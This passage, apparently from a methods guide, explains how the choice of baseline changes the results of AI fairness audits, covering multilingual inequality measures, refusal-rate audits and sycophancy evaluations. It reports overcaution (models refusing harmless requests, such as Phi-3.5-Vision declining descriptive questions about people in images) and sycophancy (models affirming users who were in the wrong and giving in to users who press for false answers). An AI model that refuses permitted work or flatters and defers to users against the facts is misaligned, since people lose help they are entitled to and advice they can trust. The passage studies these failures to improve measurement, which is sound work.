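Even where equal treatment is the right aim, a poor model can do well on a measure of equality alone. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in 63 languages and compared several measures of inequality. One is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is the average difference in score between all pairs of languages, divided by twice the mean score, so it is zero when every language has the same score.

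Because the Gini coefficient divides by the mean, it does not measure the level of performance. A model that scores 20% in one language and 30% in another has a Gini coefficient of 0.10, and so does a model that scores 60% and 90%. The second model is three times as accurate in both languages, although its gap in percentage points is also three times as wide. A model that guessed at random on four-option questions would score about 25% in every language, so its Gini coefficient would be close to 0, indicating almost perfect equality.

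Two of the tested models come close to this problem in practice. On tests of language understanding and knowledge, their results were:

| Measure | Sarvam-30B | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 35.4% | 56.2% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.110 | 0.112 |

Sarvam-30B is very slightly fairer than Aya by the Gini coefficient. But Uppadhyay and colleagues also grouped languages by how much digital text and data they have, and combined these tests with tests of reasoning. Aya averaged 47.3% in the languages with the least data, while Sarvam averaged 44.8% in those with the most. Even the group of speakers Aya serves worst therefore gets better results than any group gets from Sarvam.

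One remedy is to combine how high the scores are and how equal they are across languages in a single figure. Sen's welfare index, another measure from economics, multiplies the mean score by one minus the Gini coefficient. Averaged over the tests in the table, it is 0.325 for Sarvam and 0.502 for Aya. A minimum score for every language is easier to explain and shows which languages fall short, but someone has to decide where to set it.

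### Matching the baseline to the claim

Auditors can avoid most of these problems by writing down the claim they want to test and choosing the baseline from it.

| Claim | Suitable baseline | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model treats Black applicants worse than White ones | White applicants with the same qualifications | Signal race in the same way for both, preferably with both names and labels |
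| The model treats some group unusually well or badly | The average, or everyone else | State the weights |
| Mentioning a person's race changes the result | An unmarked prompt | Add an irrelevant label as a control |
| The model disadvantages a group when people compete | The other candidates in the same prompt | Allow ties if the product does, and rotate the order |
| The model ignores differences that matter | The correct answer to each question | Say whether law, fact or a value judgement determines it |
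| The model exaggerates who does which job | The group's share of that occupation | Give the year and country of the employment data |
| The model shows every job as open to everyone | Equal shares or another stated target | Justify the list of groups |
| The model serves every group well | A minimum score | Report each group's score as well as the gap |

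## Baselines in refusal audits

In the audits of loans and job applications, one outcome was clearly better for the person concerned. In refusal audits, the better outcome depends on the request. A model fails its user if it refuses to explain how to close a frozen computer program, but most people would want it to refuse to write a threatening letter. Refusal audits therefore need two ideal standards, a refusal rate near 0% for harmless requests and one near 100% for harmful requests.

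An auditor can't interpret a gap in refusal rates between groups without knowing which requests the model received. Suppose a model refuses 30% of requests about one religion and 20% of requests about another. If the requests are harmless, people asking about the first religion get worse service. If the requests ask for insults, the model protects members of the second religion less. If the auditor mixed both kinds of request, the gap could mean either.

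A model's result on one standard barely predicts its result on the other. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models that anyone can download. They found a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful compliance, which is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer. Four of the models show the range on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that sound risky but are mostly harmless:

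| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

A single refusal rate for OR-Bench would measure almost only over-refusal, because 99% of its prompts are harmless. An update can also make a model better at refusing harmful requests but worse at answering harmless ones. On coding-related cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

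The line between harmless and harmful requests is partly a policy choice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. An auditor who kept the old policy as the standard would count many of the newly answered requests as safety failures, while one who had always considered them harmless would count them as improvements. Anthropic also said that the safeguards on the later Fable 5.1 would keep blocking some benign requests as a precaution, so a developer's own target refusal rate for harmless requests may be above zero.

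### Refusal rates for images of five groups

In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) tested six vision-language models on AI-generated images of people from five racial or ethnic groups, with ten images per group. They asked ten questions about each image and sampled ten answers to each question. Four of the models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group, but Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision refused far more often, with unweighted mean refusal rates of 40.3% and 57.4%. The differences below are in percentage points.

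| Model and group shown | Refusal rate | From the White rate | From the unweighted mean | From the lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL: Asian | 50.8% | +14.2 | +10.5 | +15.4 |
| Qwen2-VL: Black | 35.4% | −1.2 | −4.9 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL: Hispanic | 41.4% | +4.8 | +1.1 | +6.0 |
| Qwen2-VL: Middle Eastern | 37.5% | +0.9 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2-VL: White | 36.6% | 0 | −3.7 | +1.2 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision: Asian | 64.7% | +6.4 | +7.3 | +15.6 |
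| Phi-3.5-Vision: Black | 54.4% | −3.9 | −3.0 | +5.3 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision: Hispanic | 60.5% | +2.2 | +3.1 | +11.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision: Middle Eastern | 49.1% | −9.2 | −8.3 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision: White | 58.3% | 0 | +0.9 | +9.2 |

The gap in refusal rates between questions about Asian people and questions about White people is more than twice as large in Qwen2-VL as in Phi-3.5-Vision. If the gap for Asian people is instead measured from each model's lowest rate, it is almost identical in the two models. The White baseline makes Phi-3.5-Vision look more even-handed because this model also refuses many questions about White people. Liao and colleagues compare each model's highest rate with its lowest, so they report gaps of about 15 points for both.

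Several smaller gaps change sign when the baseline changes from the refusal rate for White people to the mean rate. Qwen2-VL refuses questions about Middle Eastern people slightly more often than questions about White people, but less often than average. The refusal rate for White people is below the mean in Qwen2-VL and above it in Phi-3.5-Vision. Qwen2-VL's gap for Hispanic people keeps its sign but shrinks from 4.8 points to 1.1.

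The small gaps may come from individual images rather than from the groups. Each image accounts for a tenth of its group's answers, so if a model refused every question about one image instead of half of them, that group's rate would rise by 5 points. Liao and colleagues repeated the test with ten real photographs per group and report that the differences in refusals persisted, but don't give the rates.

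### Whether refusing was the right answer

Whether a refusal rate of 37% or 65% is too high depends on the questions. Six of the ten ask for a description, such as what stands out about the person. The other four ask for a judgement that a picture can't support, such as what kind of personality the person might have. A model that answered the first six and declined only the other four would have a refusal rate of 40% for every group.

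Qwen2-VL's average refusal rate of 40.3% is almost exactly the 40% that would result from refusing only the four personality questions, but the match could be a coincidence. Its 36.6% rate for White people could come entirely from the personality questions, or it could include refusals of up to 61% of the six descriptive questions. Its rate for Asian people was 50.8%, and refusing all four personality questions accounts for only 40 of those points, so it must have refused at least 18% of the descriptive questions. By the same calculation, Phi-3.5-Vision refused at least 15% of the descriptive questions about Middle Eastern people and at least 41% of those about Asian people. If a description is the right answer to those six questions, Phi-3.5-Vision over-refused for every group.

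Liao and colleagues say the group gaps appear in both sets of questions. They did not publish separate refusal rates for each set, which would have shown how much of each gap is over-refusal.

Even for the four personality questions, a flat refusal may not be the best answer. When Liao and colleagues asked about a person's positive qualities, InternVL2's answer included a caution that a picture doesn't reveal personality. LLaVA-NeXT, which also almost never refused, linked a Black person's facial symmetry and skin tone to personal qualities. Both models would score very well against a standard of zero refusals.

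Other models are a poor baseline for judging refusals because most of them may share a fault. *VISTA*'s "suspicion score" is high when a model gives uniform answers that differ from the average of the other models' answers. It flagged Phi-3.5-Vision's refusals because the other models answered. If most of the models had described people's characters from their faces, the score could have flagged a model that rightly declined and missed the fault the others shared.

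Liao and colleagues define refusals to include empty answers, general disclaimers that don't address the question, and explicit statements that the model won't answer. By this definition, Phi-3.5-Vision refuses 1.4 times as often as Qwen2-VL. If only the explicit statements count, it refuses 3.6 times as often (37.2% against 10.4%).

*Refusal as Silence* (2024) tested how often GPT-4V refused to classify the gender of people in images when given various personas. It refused 30.5% of the time with a White non-binary persona and 25.4% with a Hispanic one. When asked to explain its classifications, it refused more often with no persona than with one, so personas reduced refusals relative to the no-persona baseline. Whether that was an improvement depends on whether a model should guess people's gender from images.

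### When the group is the target

A group can appear in a refusal audit as the people making requests, the people described in them or the targets of harmful ones. For targets, a lower refusal rate means less protection.

For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as one for a dialogue that belittles a group, and inserted each of 41 groups into each one. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tested Gemini with its adjustable safety filter off and with the filter set to block only high-risk content.

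Averaged across the models, refusal rates were highest for transgender people, Mexicans and Jews. They were lowest for men and women; Americans, Canadians and French people; and Taoists. Responses differed significantly between groups in 15 of 16 tests. The exception was gender in GPT-4o (p = 0.21).

These results mean that the models more readily write abuse about men than about transgender people. In an audit of harmless requests, the same results would suggest that the models serve transgender people worse than men. An auditor who used Aequitas with the lowest-refusal group as the reference would therefore pick the least protected group as the best treated. Counting harmful answers instead of refusals avoids this mistake, because the group with the lowest rate is then the best protected.

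Overall, the models fell well short of near-total refusal. Two people checked a sample of 500 responses and found that about 86% were refusals. Most of the rest were partial refusals, in which the model wrote the requested text but added a disclaimer or an ethical caution.

A partial refusal should count as a pass when the request is harmless, because the user still gets an answer, though with an unnecessary warning. It should count as a failure when the request is for abuse, because the model has written the abuse and anyone can delete the warning. Merging partial refusals with full compliance would also make the coding of harmful requests more reliable. The automatic classifier in this study had an F1 score of 98 out of 100 for full refusals, but only 52 to 58 for partial refusals and full compliance, which it often confused with each other.

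The baseline also matters for combined identities. Khorramrouz and Levy paired identities that had high refusal rates with identities that had low ones, as in "Mexican men". The refusal rates for these pairs generally differed significantly from the rates for the low-refusal identity alone, but not from the rates for the high-refusal identity alone. An auditor who compared Mexican men with men would probably conclude that the model's refusals give them extra protection, while one who compared them with Mexicans would probably report no difference.

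Researchers disagree about whether the rates should be equal. Khorramrouz and Levy want safeguards to judge a request by its content and intent, not by the group it names. Al Hasan and Biswas point out that the same words can do far more harm to some targets than to others. On that view, a model may have good reason to be stricter about some groups. The disagreement matters less if the standard is near-total refusal, because rates that meet it can differ only slightly.

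The right baseline is harder to choose when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) found that a GPT model refused to transform images of people more often when the prompt contained "gay" than when it contained "straight". If such transformations only produce stereotypes, the model should refuse both prompts and the lower rate for "straight" is the failure, but if they are harmless, the failure is the higher rate for "gay".

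### Unequal mixes of toxic and benign prompts

Many published prompt sets contain both toxic and benign prompts, in proportions that vary by group. This alone can create a gap in refusal rates. In this invented example, the model treats the two groups identically:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that are toxic | 60% | 40% |
| Refusal rate on benign prompts | 5% | 5% |
| Refusal rate on toxic prompts | 90% | 90% |
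| Overall refusal rate | 56% | 39% |
| Overall rate adjusted to a 50–50 mix | 47.5% | 47.5% |

Al Hasan and Biswas make the adjustment in the last row. They average each group's refusal rates on benign and toxic prompts using the mix in the whole prompt set, so that every group has the same weights. They subtract the adjusted rate from the overall rate and call the difference Δ. It is +8.5 points for X and −8.5 for Y.

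Writing out the two averages shows what Δ measures. If *q*_g is the toxic share of group g's prompts and *q* the toxic share of the whole set, then

Δ = (*q*_g − *q*) × (refusal rate on toxic prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts),

where both refusal rates are for group g. If a group has the same mix as the whole set, Δ is zero no matter how badly the model treats that group. Δ is therefore the part of the overall rate that comes from the prompt set. Al Hasan and Biswas's table of results labels positive values as over-protection, which is a misreading. To look for unequal treatment, an auditor should compare the adjusted rates and ignore Δ.

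The adjustment is small when they apply it to ToxiGen, a set of about 251,000 statements, half of them toxic, about 13 groups. For Llama 3 8B, Δ ranges from −0.96 points for prompts about women to +1.16 for prompts about physical disability. (The text gives 2.16 for another model, Teuken, but Teuken's largest value in the table is 0.88.) The adjustment could be much larger in a dataset where some groups appear mainly in hate speech.

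Equal adjusted rates don't guarantee equal treatment either. If the model refused 15% of benign and 80% of toxic prompts about X, but 5% and 90% of those about Y, both adjusted rates would still be 47.5%. The model would treat X worse in both subsets, but the differences would cancel out in the adjusted rates. Only a comparison within each subset would show this.

On ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts about Jewish people, its highest rate for any group, compared with 8.6% of benign prompts overall. It also gave unsafe answers to 0.19% of toxic prompts about Jewish people and 0.04% of those about Muslims. Those percentages correspond to roughly 19 and 4 answers, so the evidence for this difference is much weaker than for the difference in refusals.

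The choice of judge matters far more for harmful compliance than for over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas used two other language models as judges to classify the answers. Llama 3.1 8B's over-refusal rate was 8.6% with one judge and 8.7% with the other, but its harmful compliance rate was 0.11% and 1.12%. This tenfold gap is much larger than the differences between groups.

Averages over models can also mislead. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models protect people with disabilities less than other groups. Their table gives little support for this beyond one model, Airavata, which gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability. With Airavata included, the average rate of unsafe answers across models is 0.75% for mental disability and 0.65% for women. Without it, the order reverses, with 0.36% for mental disability and 0.47% for women.

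### What happens to refusals in a bias score

Many bias audits score the content of a model's answers, but a refusal has almost no content to score. Suppose a model receives 100 harmless prompts about group X and 100 about group Y. It refuses 50 of the prompts about X and gives biased answers to 10 of the other 50. It refuses 10 of the prompts about Y and gives biased answers to 9 of the other 90.

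| Treatment of refusals | X | Y | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped before scoring | 10 of 50 (20%) | 9 of 90 (10%) | 2.0 |
| Counted as unbiased answers | 10 of 100 (10%) | 9 of 100 (9%) | 1.1 |
| Counted as failures | 60 of 100 (60%) | 19 of 100 (19%) | 3.2 |

Dropping the refusals hides the largest difference between the groups, which is that the model refuses half the prompts about X. Counting refusals as unbiased responses is worse, because each extra refusal then makes the model look fairer to X.

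Kashif and colleagues showed both effects with real models. One of their datasets had prompts about everyday situations, such as renting a room to someone with a mental illness. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15. The usual filter would have removed all these refusals before scoring.

Putting the refusals back lowered the measured bias against North Koreans. One AI judge had flagged answers about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans, and this ratio fell to 2.03. Another judge's ratio fell from 4.96 to 3.78. The bias measured with HurtLex, a word list, rose, but only because the list includes the word "can", which matched the "can't" in the refusals.

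Even a more accurate judge can't detect differences in refusal rates between groups if it reads one answer at a time. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates by group alongside the bias found in completed answers. They caution that Llama may have refused because of sanctions on North Korea rather than because of people's nationality.

Other audits handle refusals differently:

- *Leave them out.* In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B answered a survey about abortion in the role of various women. It refused for 75.0% of the personas whose race was "Other" and 8.1% of the White ones, so any analysis of the completed surveys would largely exclude the first group.
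- *Drop the whole request.* *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) omits ten requests so that it can compare ten models on the same set. This keeps the comparison fair for the remaining requests, but it removes those most likely to reveal unequal refusals. The study reports refusal rates by gender separately.
- *Ask again.* The researchers behind *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reran refused prompts after recording the initial refusal rates. The final answers then represent a user who persists.
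- *Use a substitute.* Claude Fable 5 can hand a blocked request to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published one set of scores that included the substitute's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

Each choice can be reasonable, but readers need to know which one the auditor made and how many refusals it affected in each group.

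### Requests for clarification

*Dialect vs Demographics* counts requests for clarification as refusals, and this choice reverses the order of two groups in the study. The researchers gave unfinished sentences from Wikipedia to the model Gemma 3 12B and asked for a one-sentence response. Some prompts began with a profile such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", and each profile appeared with 2,201 sentences.

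| Profile | Explicit refusals | Requests for clarification | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 15 | 440 | 20.7% |
| Black | 7 | 630 | 28.9% |
| Singaporean | 6 | 408 | 18.8% |
| None | 5 | 95 | 4.5% |

The model explicitly refused the White user about twice as often as the Black user (15 times to 7), though a difference that small could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.13). If requests for clarification also count as refusals, it refused the Black user 8 percentage points more often, which is far more than chance would explain.

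The researchers argue that the sentences were identical for every profile, so genuine confusion would have affected them all equally. This is good evidence that the profile changed the model's behaviour, but it doesn't make a question equivalent to a refusal. Asking someone to finish an incomplete sentence is fairly natural, and the user can still get an answer by replying. An auditor could report questions and refusals separately, or test how often a simple reply produces the answer.

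Adding the White profile to the unmarked prompt raised the combined rate by 16 points, twice the difference between the White and Black profiles. That increase may have little to do with race, because the profile also includes the user's gender, their job and the sentence "I need help with this". A profile that gave the user's job but not their race would have been a useful control.

### An order of work for auditors

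1. Decide whether the group is asking, being described or being targeted.
2. Sort the requests by the correct response before running the model. Some should get an answer, some a refusal, and some an answer that corrects a false assumption. Have several people label them, record disagreements, and state which policy and date the labels follow.
3. Fix a standard for each set, such as a 2% ceiling on refusals of harmless requests and a 1% ceiling on unsafe answers to harmful ones.
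4. Decide how to code responses that are neither plain answers nor plain refusals. The table below is one option.
5. Give every group the same requests. If that is impossible, as with real conversations, compare groups separately by topic as well as by harmfulness. In *Framing the Narrative*, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of prompts about abortion but 2.5% of those about Ukraine, so a difference in what people ask about could easily look like a difference in treatment.
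6. Compare the groups within each set, using a stated baseline, and check each group against the standard. Each set needs enough prompts for its own comparison.
7. Publish the number of prompts, refusals and scored answers for every group, so that readers can recalculate a bias score with a different denominator.

| Response | To a harmless request | To a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Success | Failure |
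| Answer with a disclaimer | Success, with the disclaimer recorded | Failure |
| Request for clarification | Delay, reported separately | Success, unless a reply then produces the harmful answer |
| Refusal | Failure | Success |
| Empty answer | Failure | No harm done, but reported separately as a possible malfunction |

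## Baselines in sycophancy evaluations

In refusal audits, the target rate can be near 0% for harmless requests and near 100% for harmful ones. Sycophancy evaluations have no such target for agreement, because users are sometimes right. Researchers have tried four baselines instead: how often people agree with the user, how the model answers someone on the other side of the dispute, how far a rational listener would change their mind, and the model's own first answer.

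### Three baselines in one study

The study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, uses a different baseline for each of its three sets of prompts. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint and are averages over 11 models.

| Prompts | Models affirm the user's action | Human baseline | Origin of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for general advice | 87% | 39% | Replies from Reddit users and advice columnists |
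| 2,000 Reddit posts about a conflict | 51% | 0% | The researchers kept only posts whose author the community had judged to be in the wrong |
| About 6,500 statements about problematic actions | 47% | None | – |

For the general advice and the statements, the rate counts only answers that take an explicit position on what the user did.

The abstract in *Science*, as quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), reports that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives this as "49 percent more likely than a human", which is a relative difference. Based on the preprint's counts, the figure is almost certainly a difference in percentage points. Human replies affirmed the user in 369 of 943 cases (39.1%). The 11 models' rates were 48.3 points higher on average, or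 49.5 points higher when all their answers are pooled. A model that was 49% more likely than a human to affirm the user would do so 58% of the time, but even the lowest of the 11, Mistral 7B, did so 77% of the time. In relative terms, the models affirmed users about 123% more often than humans did.

The gap also depends on which answers count. Most answers from both humans and models took no explicit position, and the main measure leaves these out. Over all answers to the general advice questions, the shares are:

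| Answer | Humans | Models, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly affirms the action | 12.3% | 24.9% |
| Explicitly rejects it | 19.2% | 3.2% |
| Takes no explicit position | 68.5% | 71.8% |

On this count, the models affirmed users only 12.6 percentage points more often than humans did, and two of them, Mistral 7B and Qwen, no longer exceeded the human rate. The relative difference in criticism was larger, with humans telling users they were wrong six times as often as the models did. If the models had affirmed users as often as humans did but kept their own low rate of rejection, they would still have scored 79% on the main measure. The headline gap therefore mostly reflects a lack of criticism, although the phrase "affirmed users' actions more often" suggests extra praise.

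Cheng and colleagues had a good reason to leave out answers that took no position. Two annotators agreed on only 49% of cases when they had to separate implicit affirmation from neutral replies, but on 84% when they only had to tell affirmation from rejection. However, leaving those answers out means that each model's score covers a different selection of prompts. On the statements about problematic actions, GPT-5 affirmed the user in 57% of the answers that took a position and Gemini in 25%. But GPT-5 took a position in only 502 of about 6,400 answers. As a share of all answers, GPT-5 affirmed the user 4.4% of the time and Gemini 9.1%, which reverses their order.

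### What a baseline of zero hides

The 51% result for the Reddit conflicts looks stark beside a human rate of 0%. But Cheng and colleagues had the models reply with one of two verdicts, at fault or not at fault, and a model that picked at random would have sided with the user in 50% of these posts. The result therefore can't distinguish a model that flatters users from one that judges conflicts badly. (When the models could answer freely, the average was 56%.)

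Posts whose authors the community had cleared would help separate the two explanations, because a flatterer would clear nearly all of those authors and a random judge would clear only half. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, included 2,000 such posts alongside 2,000 whose authors were in the wrong. But its headline figure is again the share of guilty authors that the models cleared, which averaged 42% and ranged from 18% to 65% across models.

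A baseline of 0% also exaggerates human agreement. The verdict comes from the top-voted comment, and other readers may have disagreed. If individual readers matched that verdict 85% of the time, a new group of readers would find 15% of the same posters not at fault. The models would then exceed the human rate by 36 points instead of 51.

The statements about problematic actions have no human affirmation rate, so a reader is likely to compare the 47% with zero. Cheng and colleagues took single sentences from an advice forum and used a language model to sort them by type of harm. When two annotators checked 388 of the sentences, one thought that 97% described something harmful to affirm, and the other thought 85% did. By the second annotator's standard, a model could affirm about one statement in seven without doing anything wrong. Context would also matter. In one sentence from the gossip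 and betrayal category, the writer gave in and told a friend who a certain person was, which could be a betrayal or a kindness.

### Strangers, friends and counsellors

The 39% baseline for general advice is mostly the rate at which top-voted Reddit replies affirm the person asking, which may differ from the rate for an average reply. Of the 3,027 questions, 1,847 came from a Reddit forum for practical tips, 983 from one about relationships and 158 from one for general advice. Nearly all the replies taken from these forums were the top-voted ones. The other 39 questions came with answers from professional columnists.

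Shaoshuai Meng, a researcher at Peking University, raised a broader objection in a July 2026 letter in *Science*. In the passages Simanaitis quotes, Meng argued that highly rated comments and expert responses may not capture real social interaction, and that people flatter each other too. A friend has reasons to be supportive that a stranger lacks. A counsellor might not judge the action at all, and a measure that counts only explicit judgements would then drop most of the counsellor's replies.

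Suppose friends affirmed the user's action in 70% of the replies that took a position, and counsellors in 20%. The models' rate of 87% would then be 17 percentage points above the friends' rate and 67 points above the counsellors'. Both comparisons would be accurate, but we couldn't use them to determine which role the model should play.

The researchers largely accept this. In their response, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), they write that the appropriate baseline depends on the social role people expect of AI, and that any single human baseline is imperfect because users give one system several roles. They chose people with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as a neutral source. They also report that their findings held against a second baseline, the judgements of online crowdworkers, but they give no rate for it, so readers cannot tell how much the gap changed.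 Crowdworkers are also strangers, so this baseline tests whether Reddit is unusual but does not address Meng's point about closer relationships. The response leaves open whether comparing models with friends would widen or narrow the gap.

A good argument for keeping strangers as the baseline is that people who ask a model whether they were wrong often want an outside opinion. Some participants in the experiments described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". If users think they are getting a neutral verdict, the relevant comparison is a neutral person, even if their friends would have been kinder. A friend baseline would also treat ordinary flattery between friends as acceptable. It could support a claim that a model flatters users more than people close to them do, but it can't show that the flattery is harmless.

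The study's experiments on users also have a baseline problem. The Decoder reports that a sycophantic model reduced people's willingness to apologise or resolve a conflict by up to 28%. In the preprint, that figure comes from an experiment in which participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI's answer. The comparison group read an answer telling them they were in the wrong. In a second experiment, with live conversations, the reduction was 10%, and the researchers had instructed the comparison model to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Neither experiment included a neutral answer or a group that talked to no model. The results therefore show that telling people they are right has a different effect from telling them they are wrong, but not how much of the difference is due to flattery rather than criticism.

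### Hearing both sides from the same model

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for social sycophancy, which it defines as protecting the user's self-image too much. A model's disagreement with Reddit users may reflect different moral norms rather than sycophancy, so *ELEPHANT* adds a comparison that does not require the model to share the community's norms.

Part of the benchmark still compares models with people. For each kind of behaviour, the score is the model's rate minus the human rate on the same prompts. On general advice, the averages over 11 models are:

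| Behaviour | Models | Humans | Score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% | +50 |
| Avoids giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% | +63 |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% | +28 |

The researchers had no human replies for another set, 3,777 statements that rest on a doubtful assumption, such as "I still believe he was my soulmate." The models failed to challenge the assumption 86% of the time. Cheng and colleagues subtract a default baseline of 50%, which they call random chance, to get a score of +36 points. Readers can choose a baseline of 0% instead, which gives +86. The researchers consider 50% cautious because a model can accept half the assumptions and still score zero. But people accepted the user's framing in 60% of the general advice questions. If they did the same with these statements, the score would be +26.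 They might well challenge more of them, though, because the researchers selected the statements for their weak assumptions.

The comparison within a single model uses 1,591 conflicts in which the community judged that the original poster was not at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's perspective, and the model under test judged both versions. On average, the models told both people that they were not at fault in 48% of the conflicts. If one party was to blame, at least one of those two verdicts must be wrong, whichever moral norms the model follows.

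The natural baseline is again zero, since a consistent judge would never clear both sides. But a model that chose its verdicts at random would clear both in 25% of pairs. A model that was lenient with everyone, and independently cleared 69% of the people it judged, would clear both in 0.69 × 0.69 = 48%. Two additions to the test would help to separate these cases from sycophancy:

- *Count the pairs in which the model blames both sides.* A random judge would blame both as often as it cleared both. If a model clears both in 48% of pairs and blames both in 2%, its inconsistency favours the user.
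- *Retell each conflict in the third person.* A model that is lenient with everyone would clear both parties as often as before. A sycophantic model would do so less often, because neither party would be the user.

Another weakness is that GPT-4o's rewritten stories may make the guilty party sound better than the original poster did. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, print one pair in which a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to take a much-needed night off. A thoughtful person might blame neither of them, but the test allows only "at fault" or "not at fault" and would score that view as sycophantic. Having different people judge each version would show how often humans also find neither party at fault, and that rate would be a better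 baseline than zero.

Klem and Peters ran 1,000 of these pairs on newer models, through both the API that researchers use and the ordinary chat product. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the API but in 43.0% through the chat product. ChatGPT-5.3 did the opposite, clearing both sides 24.2 percentage points more often in the chat product. Random variation probably doesn't explain these differences, because three repeated attempts in the chat products gave the same result for 91% of the pairs.

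### How far a rational listener would move

A person's opinion can be evidence. If a user says that a local restaurant has closed, a model should become more confident that it has. BASIL (Bayesian Assessment of Sycophancy in LLMs) uses this idea to set a baseline for questions with no agreed answer. According to *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), BASIL treats a model as sycophantic to the extent that it moves further towards the user's position than a rational agent would after seeing the same evidence.

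The rational amount comes from Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing this opinion if the claim is true ÷ chance of hearing it if the claim is false).

In an invented example, a user asks whether a colleague left them off an email on purpose. Before the user gives an opinion, the model puts the probability that it was deliberate at 40%, or odds of 0.67. The user then says they think it was deliberate. If people in this position say so 60% of the time when it was deliberate and 30% when it was an accident, they are twice as likely to say it when it is true. The odds therefore double to 1.33, or a probability of 57%.

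Suppose the model instead moves to 80%. Of that 40-point shift, 17 points are justified and 23 are excessive. A test that only checked whether the model changed its answer would treat moves to 57% and 80% alike, since both turn a "probably not" into a "probably". It would count the rational update to 57% as sycophancy. Like any flip rate, it would also miss a model that moved from 10% to 45% because of a worthless opinion.

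Even the excessive part may not be specific to the user. Some models might give too much weight to anyone's opinion. The auditor can check by attributing the same opinion to someone else who knows equally much about the situation:

| Situation | Probability that it was deliberate |
|---|---|
| No opinion in the prompt | 40% |
| Rational response to the opinion | 57% |
| Model's response when a third party holds the opinion | 65% |
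| Model's response when the user holds it | 80% |

This model is 8 points too suggestible in general and moves another 15 points because the opinion is the user's. Only those 15 points measure deference to the user. Klem and Peters cite earlier work that found a similar difference between prompts beginning "I believe" and "They believe".

To apply this standard, the auditor has to decide how informative the user's opinion is, and Ye and colleagues note that what determines a rational baseline is an open question. Users often know more about their own lives than a third party does, which would justify a larger shift, but they may also judge their own conflicts less fairly. The standard also assumes that the model's stated probabilities reflect how it actually answers. It takes the model's starting point as given, so a model that began with a false belief and updated it correctly would pass.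 It covers only beliefs, so it can't measure how much praise a poem deserves.

The auditor can avoid choosing a single figure for how informative the opinion is by reporting a break-even value. Moving from 40% to 80% multiplies the odds by six, from 0.67 to 4. The shift is therefore excessive unless the user would be at least six times as likely to hold this opinion if the claim were true than if it were false. Readers can judge whether that is plausible.

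### Counting only answers that were right at first

Many sycophancy tests on factual questions use the model's own first answer as the baseline. The auditor asks a question, keeps it only if the model answers correctly, and then has a user insist on a wrong answer. Without this filter, a model that would have given the user's wrong answer anyway would look sycophantic.

The filter means that each model is scored on a different set of questions. Suppose a test has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, and that two models each give in to the user on 10% of the easy questions they first answered correctly and 50% of the hard ones. Model X first answers all the easy questions and 10 of the hard ones correctly, so it gives in on 11 of 70 (16%). Model Y first answers every question correctly and gives in on 26 of 100 (26%). Model Y, the more knowledgeable model, looks more sycophantic only because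 a larger share of the questions it is scored on are hard.

In August 2026, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues checked for this problem in *Talked Out of the Truth*. They asked five models 462 questions about images, including clock faces, medical slides, maths problems and photographs used to test for stereotypes. They then recalculated the results on 126 of the 127 questions that all five models had first answered correctly, leaving out the one clock question among them. The table shows how often the models, in their written reasoning, gave in to a user who pressed for the wrong answer in the same message as the question.

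| Model | Questions first answered correctly | Gave in, on its own questions | Gave in, on the 126 shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 214 | 61.4% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 251 | 44.0% | 34.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 285 | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.2 | 300 | 37.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 308 | 17.9% | 6.0% |

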